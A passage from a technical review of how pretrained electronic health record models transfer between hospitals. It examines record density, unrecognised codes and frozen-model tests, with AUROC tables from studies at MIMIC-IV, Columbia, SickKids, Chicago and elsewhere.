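Each row of the table covers one day of a patient's stay in intensive care, with a slot for the last result of each laboratory test and 24 hourly slots for each vital sign. Many slots are empty because nobody took the measurement. Pretraining hides a random quarter of the filled slots, and the model learns to reconstruct them from the rest. The encoder, which builds the patient's representation, never receives the hidden or empty slots. The model isn't trained to reconstruct the empty slots because there is no true value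 to check against.

This design removes differences in how often hospitals repeat a test within a day, because a patient with eight potassium results and a patient with one each fill a single slot for that day. It keeps other information about the observation process, because the encoder's input identifies which slots the values come from and therefore what staff measured.

Xiang and colleagues pretrained AID-MAE on 92,938 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV and transferred it to the PhysioNet Challenge 2012 dataset. That dataset has 11,987 stays, fewer laboratory tests and no data on drugs that raise blood pressure.

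| AUROC on PhysioNet 2012 | Death in hospital | Acute kidney injury |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the raw values | 0.727 | 0.748 |
| AID-MAE from MIMIC-IV, frozen | 0.731 | 0.697 |
| AID-MAE from MIMIC-IV, fine-tuned | 0.786 | 0.770 |
| AID-MAE pretrained on PhysioNet, fine-tuned | 0.782 | 0.773 |

With both models frozen, AID-MAE scored higher than DuETT, which marks missing values with placeholders, by 0.022 for death and 0.035 for kidney injury. Xiang and colleagues take this as a sign that AID-MAE's representations generalise. But the frozen model barely matched a plain logistic regression on death and scored well below it on kidney injury. Fine-tuning closed the gap and made the transferred model about as good as one pretrained on the PhysioNet data.

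The test is also easier than transfer to a new hospital. The PhysioNet data differ in patients, years and available measurements, but they come from MIMIC-II, an older database from the same Boston hospital.

Xiang and colleagues varied the share of hidden measurements from 12.5% to 75% and found little difference, with the AUROC for death staying between 0.873 and 0.877. Some variables are recorded far less often than others. Serum sodium is missing on about 7% of patient-days, and arterial oxygen saturation on more than 88%. To make up for this, they also tried hiding rarely measured variables more often, but neither this nor the reverse was consistently better than choosing at random. All of these comparisons used MIMIC-IV for both training and testing, so they do not show whether varying the hidden measurements prepares a model for a hospital with different gaps in its records.

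Two other experiments with AID-MAE changed the records. Filling in missing values with statistical estimates before pretraining reduced the AUROC for death on the PhysioNet data from 0.782 to 0.739. Replacing the hourly vital signs and drug doses in MIMIC-IV with daily values lowered the area under the precision–recall curve for death, a measure of how many patients flagged as high-risk die, from 0.498 to 0.457. The hourly readings therefore held useful information that the daily values lacked, which is consistent with Pike's results.

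### Light and heavy users of care at Columbia

For models that take in whole event sequences, the available evidence compares patients with thin and full records at the same hospital. Jeanselme and colleagues divided Columbia's patients into thirds by their number of active days per year. For each third they compared a model's AUROC with its AUROC in the other two thirds together, and reported the largest difference:

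gap = max |AUROC in one third − AUROC in the rest|.

The table compares the best conventional baseline with a Mamba model that Jeanselme and colleagues pretrained at Columbia, using the same architecture as the Stanford model. It gives results for some of the 14 tasks, with 100,000 labelled examples. The last row averages the published figures for all 14 tasks.

| Outcome | Gap, baseline | Gap, Mamba | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, Mamba |
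|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long hospital stay | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.829 | 0.784 |
| Death in hospital | 0.077 | 0.054 | 0.914 | 0.882 |
| Readmission | 0.078 | 0.043 | 0.765 | 0.757 |
| Heart attack | 0.261 | 0.100 | 0.828 | 0.816 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.234 | 0.118 | 0.714 | 0.744 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.226 | 0.021 | 0.807 | 0.708 |
| Mean of all 14 tasks | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The other five pretrained models had mean gaps of 0.08 to 0.12. Pretrained models had smaller gaps than the baseline in 78 of 84 comparisons. The exceptions mostly involved rare diseases. For chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, CEHR-BERT had a gap of 0.416, compared with 0.260 for the baseline.

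Jeanselme and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to pretraining on a large and varied population. The inputs may also matter, because the conventional baselines use counts of each patient's events, which depend directly on how much is recorded. A model that ranked patients mainly by how much care they used could get a high AUROC overall, because heavy users are sicker, but still do badly within a group of patients who use similar amounts.

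A model can have a small gap and still perform poorly overall. On schizophrenia, Mamba performed almost equally well across the thirds, but its overall AUROC was 0.10 below the baseline's. On leukaemia, CORE-BEHRT had a smaller gap than the baseline, but its AUROC was 0.468, which is worse than guessing. The gaps are published without a sign, so readers cannot tell whether the models did worse for light or heavy users.

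Some gaps are very uncertain. The baseline's gap for type 2 diabetes has a standard deviation of 0.104, and taking the largest of several noisy differences inflates the result. Very short observation periods may also distort the thirds for the 11 diagnosis tasks. The tasks on long stays, death and readmission avoid this problem because they require two years of observation. They also have enough cases to estimate most gaps fairly precisely, and on these tasks the pretrained model's advantage is a modest 0.02 to 0.04.

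### Repetitive and irregular records at Stanford

Wornow and colleagues made a similar comparison at Stanford, using two features of the record related to density. Repetition is the share of a patient's distinct codes that appear more than once. If a record lists diabetes three times and hypertension and metformin once each, its repetition is one third. Irregularity is the standard deviation of the time between consecutive events. They sorted patients into quarters on each measure and averaged each quarter's Brier score (lower is better) over 14 tasks.

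| Mamba model | Least repetitive quarter | Most repetitive quarter | Least irregular quarter | Most irregular quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window of about 1,000 tokens | 0.0644 | 0.0790 | 0.0693 | 0.0764 |
| Window of about 16,000 tokens | 0.0605 | 0.0746 | 0.0641 | 0.0723 |

Wornow and colleagues found that a longer window improved performance in every quarter of patients but hardly changed the differences between quarters. The most repetitive quarter scored 23% worse than the least repetitive with either window, and the difference between the irregularity quarters grew slightly. They conclude that models with longer windows are more robust to repetition and irregularity, but the improvement was not specific to patients with repetitive or irregular records. It also did not extend to every architecture, since Hyena, another design for long sequences, did worse in every quarter with the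 longer window.

The Brier score makes these differences hard to interpret because it rises with the frequency of the outcome. Predicting the average risk p for every patient gives a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.065 for an outcome that affects 7% of patients and 0.082 for one that affects 9%. The second score is 26% higher even though the predictions are equally skillful. Patients with repetitive records probably have more chronic disease and more bad outcomes, so some of the 23% difference may reflect only how often the outcome occurs. Wornow and colleagues chose the Brier score because some of their groups contained only patients with the outcome or only patients without it, and AUROC is undefined for such groups.

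The repetition measure also counts both potassium tests repeated in intensive care, which add new information, and diagnoses copied forward from the last visit, which don't. Wornow and colleagues list this as a limitation.

Wornow and colleagues found that later events in Stanford's patient records were harder to predict than earlier ones, whereas later words in ordinary text are easier to predict because more context precedes them. They measured this in 20,000 patients using perplexity, the exponential of the average pretraining loss, and suggest that the cause is disease becoming more complex with age. Another possible cause is that most Stanford patients have short records, so events thousands of positions into a record come only from heavy users of healthcare, whose events may be harder to predict throughout their records.

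### Density within a hospital and between hospitals

Rusanov and colleagues found that patients with full records at Columbia and its affiliates were generally sicker than patients with thin ones. Comparing thirds of Columbia's patients by record density therefore means comparing different levels of illness under largely the same recording habits. When a model is moved to another hospital, the patients may be similarly ill but recorded under different habits.

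Suppose that at Hospital A the yearly risk of death is 2.5% for patients with 10 active days and 5% for patients with 20. A model that learned this could be equally accurate for light and heavy users. Hospital B treats identical patients but schedules twice as many follow-up visits, which don't affect their health. A patient who would have 10 active days at A has 20 at B, so the model predicts a 5% risk when the true risk is 2.5%. The comparison of thirds at A would not have revealed this error. If every patient's visits doubled, the ranking would stay the same and a local classifier could correct the predicted risks. But if only B's diabetes clinic scheduled the extra visits, the model would also rank that clinic's patients too high.

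The within-hospital comparison is also easier because pretraining and classifier training both used records from all three of Columbia's thirds, so the model had already learned what a thin record usually means there. A large gap between the thirds would still be a bad sign for a move to a hospital where most records are thin, but a small gap is much weaker evidence that the move would go well. Mamba had the smallest mean gap of the six pretrained models at Columbia, yet the version pretrained at Stanford did consistently worse at Columbia than the version pretrained locally.

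## Experiments on codes the model does not recognise

Even when a hospital records a lot about a patient, a model trained elsewhere can receive very little of that information, because events outside the model's vocabulary are left out of its input.

Suppose the invented patient with diabetes goes to a target hospital that records more about her than the original clinic did, but uses local codes for much of it.

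| Date | Recorded event | In the vocabulary? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Diagnosis: type 2 diabetes | Yes |
| 3 March | Blood glucose, 182 mg/dL | Yes |
| 3 March | HbA1c, local code | No |
| 3 March | Metformin, local product code | No |
| 17 March | Telephone review, local code | No |
| 14 April | Blood glucose, 131 mg/dL | Yes |
| 14 April | Metformin repeated, local product code | No |
| 2 June | Eye screening, local code | No |

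The hospital recorded eight events on four days, but the model's input has only three events on two days, so code coverage is 38%. The input is also misleading, because the patient's glucose falls without any sign of treatment. At the source hospital, a patient with this record may have had no medication, so the model would predict as if she were untreated.

### Coverage of codes and coverage of events

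Coverage can be measured by distinct codes or by recorded events, and the two figures can differ widely. In *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) applied CLMBR-T-Base, an earlier Stanford model with a vocabulary of 26,249 codes, to 387,464 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. After about two weeks of mapping, they had matched 16% of the cohort's 50,702 codes to the model's vocabulary, and these matched codes accounted for 25% of the cohort's events.

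Coverage also varies by type of event. Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, ran the same model on records from a hospital in Pavia, Italy. When the vocabulary lacked a code, they looked for an equivalent or a more general parent code, up to three levels away. They report coverage of 98% for diagnoses, 75% for procedures, 69% for laboratory tests and 36% for drugs. The model's input could therefore include nearly all of a patient's diagnoses but omit much of the treatment.

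Using parent codes raises coverage but loses detail. For example, a code for diabetes with kidney damage might be replaced by one for diabetes alone and would still count as covered.

### A children's model on adult records

In their tokenisation study, Guo and colleagues tested frozen transfer from SickKids to MIMIC-IV. The SickKids vocabulary had no token for 69.8% of MIMIC-IV's events. The share was above 85% for codes without a value and for tests with a text result. On 13 tasks, the researchers compared the transferred models with models pretrained on MIMIC-IV. The table gives AUROCs for the best model of each kind.

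| Task at MIMIC-IV | Pretrained at SickKids, frozen | Pretrained on MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.883 | 0.932 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.785 | 0.833 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.816 | 0.852 |
| Low glucose | 0.764 | 0.815 |
| High glucose | 0.920 | 0.935 |
| High haemoglobin | 0.723 | 0.659 |
| Mean of all 13 tasks | 0.815 | 0.842 |

The mean loss of 0.027 is smaller than the usual loss because it includes high haemoglobin, the only outcome on which the SickKids model did better. That result may be due to chance, since high haemoglobin occurred in 88 of 58,403 admissions. Without that outcome, the mean loss is 0.035. For death in hospital, the share of patient pairs that the model ranked wrongly rose from 6.8% to 11.7%.

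Even so, 0.035 is a small loss for a model that recognised only about 30% of the events. One likely reason is that MIMIC-IV patients have so many events. They average about 526 each, so the model could still use about 159 per patient, nearly twice the SickKids average of 84.

Some types of event were also more likely to be missing than others. Numeric test results must have been missing less often than average, since the other types were missing more often. Ten of the 13 tasks predict abnormal laboratory results, for which earlier numeric results are probably the best guide. The other three tasks, which predict death, long stays and readmission, had a mean loss of 0.044, compared with 0.031 for the laboratory tasks other than high haemoglobin.

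Records are usefully repetitive, because a serious illness usually appears in diagnoses, tests and drugs. When Hegselmann and colleagues removed one category of event at a time from Stanford records, their language model's predictions changed little, except when they removed laboratory results. At SickKids, adding every test value to a model that had only the codes raised its mean AUROC by just 0.009.

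The SickKids and MIMIC-IV datasets differ in much more than vocabulary. The median age at admission was 7 at SickKids and 54 in MIMIC-IV. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of vocabulary, population and institution. If the differences in patients and care also hurt the model, the missing codes account for only part of the loss in performance.

Some evidence suggests that age mattered. At SickKids, giving the model each patient's age in days at every event worked better than inserting gap tokens, by 0.007. At MIMIC-IV, the advantage was 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero, probably because the model had learned from children's ages. The cut-points for test values also came from children. Adults normally have higher creatinine than young children, so an ordinary adult result could fall into one of the model's high groups.

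The study also directly tested one difference in record density. Some SickKids models were pretrained on records that kept the separate stages of each test, and others on records that kept only the results. Including the extra events improved predictions at SickKids by 0.007 but made no measurable difference at MIMIC-IV, where those events were absent. The study did not test a model pretrained only on results and then used at a hospital where every test produces three events.

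### Changing the names but keeping the patients

To separate the effects of vocabulary and population, researchers need to change the codes while keeping the same patients. The SickKids group did this in a later study, *PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026). They built a model that takes in a text description of each event instead of a token from a fixed list.

PORTER pairs each event with a short description, such as "Measurement: glucose". A text encoder, which is a type of language model, turns the description into a list of numbers called a vector. The main version uses BioLORD, an encoder trained to match biomedical names with their definitions, so different names for the same thing should get similar vectors. The encoder's weights never change. To use PORTER at a new hospital, researchers only have to encode each distinct description once.

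Test values take a separate route. PORTER expresses a result as its position in the laboratory's normal range, with 0 at the lower limit and 1 at the upper limit, and caps extreme results at −2 and 3. If the normal range for glucose is 70 to 99 mg/dL, a result of 131 becomes

(131 − 70) / (99 − 70) = 2.1.

In millimoles per litre, the result is 7.3, the range is 3.9 to 5.5, and the position is still 2.1. When the record has no normal range, PORTER uses the logarithm of the raw value, which does depend on the unit. A small network turns the scaled value into two vectors, γ and β, which adjust the vector of the description:

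h = (1 + γ) ⊙ h_text + β.

A transformer then processes the sequence of adjusted vectors. The researchers pretrained it on SickKids records to predict the next event by choosing from a fixed list of tokens, then discarded the list.

Guo and colleagues pretrained PORTER with standard OMOP names. They then rewrote the same patients' records using SickKids' own names, keeping the events, dates and outcomes the same. The two sets of names had only two descriptions in common. In a second test, they moved PORTER to MIMIC-IV. The table gives mean AUROCs over 74 tasks at SickKids and 36 at MIMIC-IV, so the last column is not directly comparable with the other two.

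| Model | SickKids, original names | SickKids, new names | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORTER | 0.884 | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| PORTER with random vectors for names | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| PORTER without test values | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.804 |
| Fixed vocabulary, original SickKids names | 0.884 | cannot run | 0.810 |
| Fixed vocabulary, pretrained on the target's records and names | – | 0.873 | 0.848 |

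With the new names, PORTER had an AUROC of 0.848, against 0.873 for a fixed-vocabulary model pretrained on those names. Guo and colleagues describe this as recovering 97.1% of the AUROC, but random ranking gives 0.5, and PORTER achieved 93% of the reference model's improvement over 0.5. Because the patients were the same, differences in age, illness or care cannot explain the gap of 0.025. The new names may have lowered PORTER's AUROC by more than this gap, since a version of PORTER pretrained on them might have beaten the reference model. PORTER's AUROC was 0.036 lower than with the original names.

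The version with random vectors assigns an arbitrary vector to each distinct description. It did well with the original names because it could learn during pretraining what each vector stood for. With the new names, nearly every vector was unfamiliar, yet the AUROC was still 0.780. The model still received test values and timing, and the local classifier could probably learn that certain vectors tended to accompany certain outcomes. A frozen model can therefore achieve a respectable AUROC even when almost all the event names are new to it, which makes the small loss in the tokenisation study less surprising.

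On MIMIC-IV, the fixed-vocabulary model had to drop 69% of events and scored 0.810. PORTER used all of them and scored 0.823, with a higher AUROC on 31 of the 36 tasks. This closed about a third of the gap to the model pretrained on MIMIC-IV. The gain did not come from keeping the events alone, because the version with random vectors also kept all of them and scored only 0.812.

The remaining gap of 0.025 could come from differences in patients and care, or from imperfect text encoding. The gap from changed names at SickKids was also 0.025, but the two tests used different tasks. The MIMIC-IV records also used OMOP names, as in pretraining, so the change in naming was smaller there.

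On MIMIC-IV, test values mattered more than the meaning of names. Removing the values lowered PORTER's AUROC by 0.019, while replacing the meaningful vectors with random ones lowered it by 0.011. Without values, PORTER scored below the fixed-vocabulary model, even though it had the name of every event. Writing the values into the descriptions as text did not help (AUROC 0.801).

Dropping events did not always lower performance. In predicting abnormally small red blood cells, the fixed-vocabulary model from SickKids scored 0.856, compared with 0.806 for PORTER and 0.766 for the model pretrained on MIMIC-IV. Cell size usually changes slowly, so an earlier measurement predicts the next one well. With most other events dropped, that measurement may have had more influence on the model's output, although the study did not test this explanation.

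### Language models across coding systems

PORTER uses text for each event, but researchers can also write out the whole record as text. Hegselmann and colleagues listed the descriptions of a patient's codes and gave the list to Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general-purpose language model that turns a document into a single vector. A simple classifier then made the predictions. On Stanford's own records, this approach and CLMBR-T-Base both had a mean AUROC of 0.769.

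In UK Biobank, the language model had an AUROC of 0.751 and CLMBR-T-Base had 0.736. To find out how much of the difference came from code coverage, the researchers restricted the language model to the codes that CLMBR-T-Base could use, and its AUROC fell to 0.743. Access to the three-quarters of events that CLMBR-T-Base could not use therefore accounted for about half of the language model's advantage, although this estimate is rough because the 95% confidence intervals of all three scores overlap. The rest could have many causes, including the language model's far larger size and its ability to take in a longer history.

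The UK Biobank data in this test had no laboratory values, which were very important to PORTER at MIMIC-IV. The language model was also slow, taking nearly 22 hours to encode the Stanford benchmark on a server with eight graphics processors, compared with about six minutes for CLMBR-T-Base. PORTER avoids most of this computation because it encodes each distinct description only once.

Kirchler, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve transferability of electronic health record-based predictions across countries*, also encode codes individually, using a language model to turn each one into a vector. Their method, GRASP, trains a transformer on these vectors to predict 21 diseases and death. They trained it on UK Biobank and tested it on records from FinnGen, a Finnish research project, and Mount Sinai in New York. They found that it improved transfer between these coding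 systems, but it does not remove every local difference. The limitations listed in *Semantic Models Improve EHR Risk Transfer*, a news summary of the work, include the need for recalibration in new populations and the lack of detailed information on the order and timing of events.

### What text descriptions cannot repair

Text descriptions can restore the metformin to the invented patient's record, because the local product code has a name that an encoder can process. They cannot restore a glucose test done at another clinic, because the record has no entry for it. They also do not capture differences in how hospitals use the same diagnosis. "Type 2 diabetes" has the same description at a hospital that codes only obvious cases and at one that also codes mild ones, although the patients' risks differ.

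Differences in visit rates also remain. If a hospital schedules twice as many follow-up appointments for the same patients, PORTER receives twice as many correctly described visits. Hegselmann and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only the most recent occurrence of each code, so ten diabetes entries count no more than one. But this discards information about how much care a patient uses. In UK Biobank, a model based on event counts predicted hospitalisation better than the language model (0.709 against 0.698), perhaps because past use of care predicts future use well.

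Recognising more codes can make predictions worse. In the earlier example, Hospital A tests lactate only in patients its doctors worry about, and Hospital B tests everyone. If B used a local lactate code that A's model did not recognise, the model would predict a 2% risk of death for every patient at B, although the true rate is 3.8%. If the model were given a text description of the code, it would recognise the test and predict 20% for everyone.

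## Tests of unchanged models at a second hospital

A hospital that borrows a model faces every difference between the two sites at once, including differences in patients, codes, clinical practice and recording habits. Several research teams have tested complete models at a second hospital without changing their weights. Some compared the borrowed model with one trained at the target hospital, which measures how much performance the hospital loses by using the borrowed model. Others compared the model's scores at its old and new hospitals. That comparison is easier, but a lower score may only mean that outcomes for the new hospital's patients are harder to predict.

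### A Stanford model at Columbia

For their benchmark, the Columbia team downloaded the public weights of a Mamba model pretrained at Stanford, froze them, and trained a logistic regression on the model's output for each of 14 tasks. For comparison, they did the same with a Mamba model that they had pretrained on Columbia's own records. The conventional baseline was nearly always boosted decision trees that used counts and other summaries of each patient's events.

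The table gives AUROCs from the benchmark's first version, *FoMoH*, with up to 100,000 labelled examples per task. The later version, quoted in earlier sections, has slightly different values for the local models. The last column and the bottom row are calculated from the published figures.

| Outcome | Best baseline | Mamba from Columbia | Mamba from Stanford | Loss from borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
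| Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia | 0.722 | 0.687 | 0.524 | 0.163 |
| Lupus | 0.697 | 0.776 | 0.649 | 0.127 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.779 | 0.751 | 0.669 | 0.082 |
| Osteoporosis | 0.720 | 0.708 | 0.645 | 0.063 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.714 | 0.053 |
| Stroke | 0.894 | 0.863 | 0.811 | 0.052 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.792 | 0.751 | 0.712 | 0.039 |
| Fatty liver disease | 0.684 | 0.709 | 0.673 | 0.036 |
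| Readmission | 0.765 | 0.752 | 0.717 | 0.035 |
| Hypertension | 0.728 | 0.722 | 0.689 | 0.033 |
| Long hospital stay | 0.838 | 0.787 | 0.756 | 0.031 |
| Death in hospital | 0.911 | 0.883 | 0.852 | 0.031 |
| Heart attack | 0.859 | 0.813 | 0.782 | 0.031 |
| Coeliac disease | 0.570 | 0.635 | 0.628 | 0.007 |
| Mean | 0.762 | 0.757 | 0.702 | 0.056 |

The Stanford model scored below the Columbia model on every task, and below the conventional baseline on every task except coeliac disease. For leukaemia, it was hardly better than chance. The median loss in AUROC from using the Stanford model instead of the Columbia model was about 0.04. Leukaemia and lupus raise the mean loss to 0.056, but because both diseases are rare, each of their AUROCs has a standard error of about 0.03.

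Pretraining at another hospital explains only part of the borrowed model's shortfall against the baseline, because the Mamba model pretrained at Columbia also trailed the baseline on 10 of the 14 tasks. The choice of model design mattered about as much as the choice of source hospital. Among the six models pretrained at Columbia, average AUROCs ranged from 0.71 for Llama, a standard language-model design, to 0.79 for CEHR-GPT, which predicts both events and the time between them.

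With 100 labelled examples per task, the Stanford model averaged 0.61, the Columbia model 0.63 and the baseline 0.64. A small hospital is more likely to have 100 labels than 100,000. The loss from using another hospital's model is smaller here, but mainly because no classifier does well with so few examples.

### Possible causes at Columbia

The Columbia team suggests that the loss may come from differences in patients, disease rates, healthcare use and record density, and from very little overlap between the two hospitals' codes. They did not test any of these explanations separately.

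Utilisation is a weaker explanation than the benchmark's averages of 118 and 29 active days suggest. Its plot of the full distribution shows that Columbia has more patients at both extremes than Stanford's public subset, including patients with an event on nearly every day. Patients observed for only one day could account for the upper extreme.

The benchmark's figures for light and heavy users provide some indirect evidence. If the Stanford model had misjudged what a full record means at Columbia, its AUROC might vary more between light and heavy users than the Columbia model's does. It varied more on seven tasks and less on the other seven. The gaps for the three hospital outcomes were similar for the two models:

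| Gap in AUROC between utilisation groups | Mamba from Columbia | Mamba from Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Long hospital stay | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Death in hospital | 0.057 | 0.068 |
| Readmission | 0.050 | 0.041 |

These figures suggest that the Stanford model did not fail mainly on patients with unusually thin or full records. They don't rule out utilisation, however, because a loss spread evenly over light and heavy users would leave the gap unchanged.

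Unfamiliar codes could plausibly explain a loss of this size even if record density had no effect. The SickKids model, which could not read most of MIMIC-IV's events, had a mean loss of about 0.035, although the change from child to adult patients may have contributed.

The Columbia result covers one model and one pair of hospitals. The model also has no representation of time, so it might handle a change in visit frequency worse than a model that encodes dates. MOTOR would have been an informative comparison because it encodes ages and dates, and it did better than Mamba when the team pretrained both at Columbia (0.78 against 0.76). MOTOR's Stanford weights are also public, but the team could not test them at Columbia because it had too little information about the measurement units in Stanford's laboratory data.

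Another experiment at Columbia showed that recording more events doesn't always help. The team pretrained Llama with and without laboratory data, which supply most of the events. Leaving out these data raised the AUROC for death from 0.847 to 0.900 and for long stays from 0.760 to 0.798, although performance fell on six of the 11 diagnosis tasks. The team suggests that a representation of fixed size has to hold more information when the input contains more. The gain for death was larger than the loss from using the Stanford model, so the type of events in a record may matter more than their number.

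### From Boston to Chicago

In *Foundation models for electronic health records*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) tested how a model transfers between two hospitals with very different amounts of data per stay. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 289,677 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV in Boston, then tested it on 90,240 other Boston stays and 53,991 stays at the University of Chicago Medical Center.

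The team used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict four outcomes: death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and admission to intensive care or mechanical ventilation after the first day. For the last two outcomes, they left out patients who had already been admitted to intensive care or ventilated. The logistic regressions also came from Boston, so unlike the classifiers at Columbia, they were not adapted to local patients.

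Codes were less of an obstacle than at Columbia because the team converted both hospitals' records to CLIF, a shared format for intensive care data, and used its broad categories as tokens. This gives both sites the same small vocabulary, but it merges some tests that doctors interpret differently, such as potassium in whole blood and in serum.

The amount of data still differed greatly between the hospitals. The first day of a stay produced an average of 97 tokens in the Boston test set and 405 in Chicago's. To find unusual stays, Burkhart and colleagues trained an isolation forest on Boston's training data. This method splits data repeatedly at random points and flags cases that are separated from the rest after few splits. It flagged 9% of Boston's test stays as outliers and 48% of Chicago's.

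The table shows AUROCs for the frozen model at both hospitals, and then for fine-tuned versions at Chicago.

| Outcome | Boston, frozen | Chicago, frozen | Chicago, fine-tuned on Boston data | Chicago, fine-tuned on Boston then Chicago data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.902 | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.783 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Later intensive care admission | 0.795 | 0.529 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
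| Later ventilation | 0.853 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

Predictions of death remained useful in Chicago, but predictions of intensive care admission were close to chance. Burkhart and colleagues suggest this is because death is a distinct and well-documented event, while admission and ventilation depend on local policy, free beds and triage rules.

### What a full first day meant at each hospital

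The published averages show that a full first-day record was a sign of intensive care in Boston but ordinary in Chicago. In Boston, the stays that the forest flagged averaged 467 tokens and the rest averaged 62. Of the flagged patients, 87% were in intensive care within the first day, compared with 8% of the others. In Chicago, even the unflagged stays averaged 352 tokens, though only 9% of those patients were in intensive care within the first day. MIMIC-IV's detailed bedside charts come from its intensive care units, so Boston's ward patients probably had vital signs taken that never reached the dataset.

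The outlier flag also lost most of its value for predicting later intensive care admissions. Among Boston patients who were not in intensive care on the first day, about 14% of flagged patients were admitted later, compared with 4% of the others. In Chicago, the figures were about 6% and 4%. These percentages are calculated from the published shares of patients admitted within 24 hours and at any time. The overall rate of later admission was almost the same at both hospitals, at just under 5%, so a difference in this rate cannot explain the drop in AUROC.

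Burkhart and colleagues also measured how far each patient's representation moved in total as the model processed each token. Every extra token can lengthen this path, so the measure partly reflects record density. A longer path was associated with death and long stays at both hospitals, but it was a significant positive predictor of later intensive care admission only in Chicago.

### Fine-tuning in Boston and Chicago

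Fine-tuning on Boston data alone raised every score in Chicago. For long stays, the AUROC rose by 0.099 in Chicago but by only 0.006 in Boston. Fine-tuning therefore avoided much of the frozen model's drop in performance between the hospitals on this outcome, without using any Chicago data. One possible explanation, which the study did not examine, is that the Boston logistic regressions gave weight to features that reflected how full the record was, and fine-tuning shifted the weight to features whose meaning varied less between the hospitals.

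The team then continued fine-tuning on 6,997 Chicago stays, about a tenth of all the stays Chicago supplied. This raised the AUROC for intensive care admission from 0.615 to 0.766 and for ventilation from 0.675 to 0.808, but lowered it for death by 0.022 and for long stays by 0.023.

A shortage of examples might explain the result for death, since the Chicago training stays included only about 150 deaths, but it doesn't explain the result for long stays, of which there were about 1,800. The training patients were all first admitted between 1 March and 5 April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting hospitals, and the test patients were first admitted from 5 May onwards. Patterns learned from those five weeks may have been misleading for predicting how long later patients stayed.

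### Record density or the pandemic?

The Boston data come from 2008 to 2019 and the Chicago data from March 2020 to March 2022, so the study cannot separate the effect of changing hospitals from the effect of changing periods. The Chicago test set also had a higher share of African American patients (65%, compared with 17% in Boston) and a lower average age (55, compared with 61).

Several findings are consistent with an explanation based on record density. First-day records in Chicago were four times as long as those at the training hospital, where records of that length usually meant intensive care. Performance fell most for the two outcomes that depend most on intensive care.

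The predictions of death used the same representations as the other predictions, yet their AUROC fell by only 0.024, so the longer records did not make the representations useless in general. At most, they changed how the representations relate to particular outcomes, which limits how much density can explain.

The frozen model predicted intensive care admission poorly for both flagged and unflagged stays in Chicago, with AUROCs of 0.507 and 0.556. But the unflagged stays were also nearly six times as long as unflagged stays in Boston, so comparing the two Chicago groups doesn't contrast dense records with thin ones and can't show how record density affects transfer.

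The pandemic may have changed which patients doctors sent to intensive care, but their decisions remained predictable. After fine-tuning on the first five weeks of Chicago data, the model predicted later admissions nearly as well as the original had in Boston. What it learned in those weeks stayed useful for much of the next two years, which fits a stable recording habit or a long-standing local admission policy better than a triage rule specific to March 2020.

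### TWICE in two public databases

A more recent test appears to give a more favourable result. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model on the intensive care records of 127,332 patients at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The model generates 50 possible futures from a patient's record at 24 hours and uses the share that contain an event as the predicted risk. It needs no classifier, so the team could apply it to MIMIC-IV and eICU without local training.

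The paper reports that TWICE matched a supervised model, a set of boosted decision trees, on MIMIC-IV and outperformed it on eICU. Both models were trained on Mass General Brigham's patients and applied to the new databases unchanged, so the comparison doesn't show how either would perform against a model trained locally.

| Mean AUROC over 17 tasks | Mass General Brigham | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
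| TWICE | 0.830 | 0.737 | 0.763 |
| Supervised model from Mass General Brigham | 0.829 | 0.741 | 0.734 |

TWICE's AUROC fell by 0.093 on MIMIC-IV and by 0.067 on eICU, more than the loss from using a borrowed model at Columbia. These falls are not directly comparable with the Columbia loss because they also include any difference in how predictable the patients are. Geography does not explain why the fall was larger on MIMIC-IV, which comes from a hospital in the same state as Mass General Brigham, than on eICU, which covers the whole United States.

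TWICE led the supervised model by 0.029 on eICU (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.048). After correction for multiple comparisons, its clear advantages were in predicting discharge from intensive care and death in hospital. At Mass General Brigham, TWICE trailed the supervised model by 0.015 on death in hospital. Choosing between the models by their scores there would therefore have meant picking the worse one for this outcome at eICU hospitals.

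Both models lost accuracy, so Lyu and colleagues argue that the losses come mostly from differences between the databases. One such difference is missing input. The team matched bedside measurements, laboratory results and medication orders to Mass General Brigham's codes, but not procedures, imaging orders, note types or diagnoses, so both models received less information than they had at the source, regardless of what the new hospitals had recorded.

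The choice of eICU hospitals also made the test easier. The team kept only the 133 of 208 hospitals where at least half of the stays had heart-rate readings and at least half had medication orders that named the drug. This was sensible for defining inputs and outcomes, but it excluded the hospitals with the thinnest records, where a difference in density might do the most harm.

Testing habits also affect which patients are included in the results. For example, a stay is included in the high-lactate prediction task only if someone measured lactate in the relevant period. The task therefore includes many healthy patients at a hospital that tests nearly everyone, but mostly sick ones at a hospital that tests only on suspicion. This difference can change the AUROC between hospitals even if the model works equally well for any given patient. TWICE also counts only the generated futures that include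 the test, and it learned from Mass General Brigham's routines when tests happen.

### Delphi-2M from Britain to Denmark

Delphi-2M, which predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's past, is the largest example of an unchanged model tested in a second country. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) report in *Medical world models in healthcare* that Delphi-2M's developers trained the model on 0.4 million participants in UK Biobank and validated it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its parameters.

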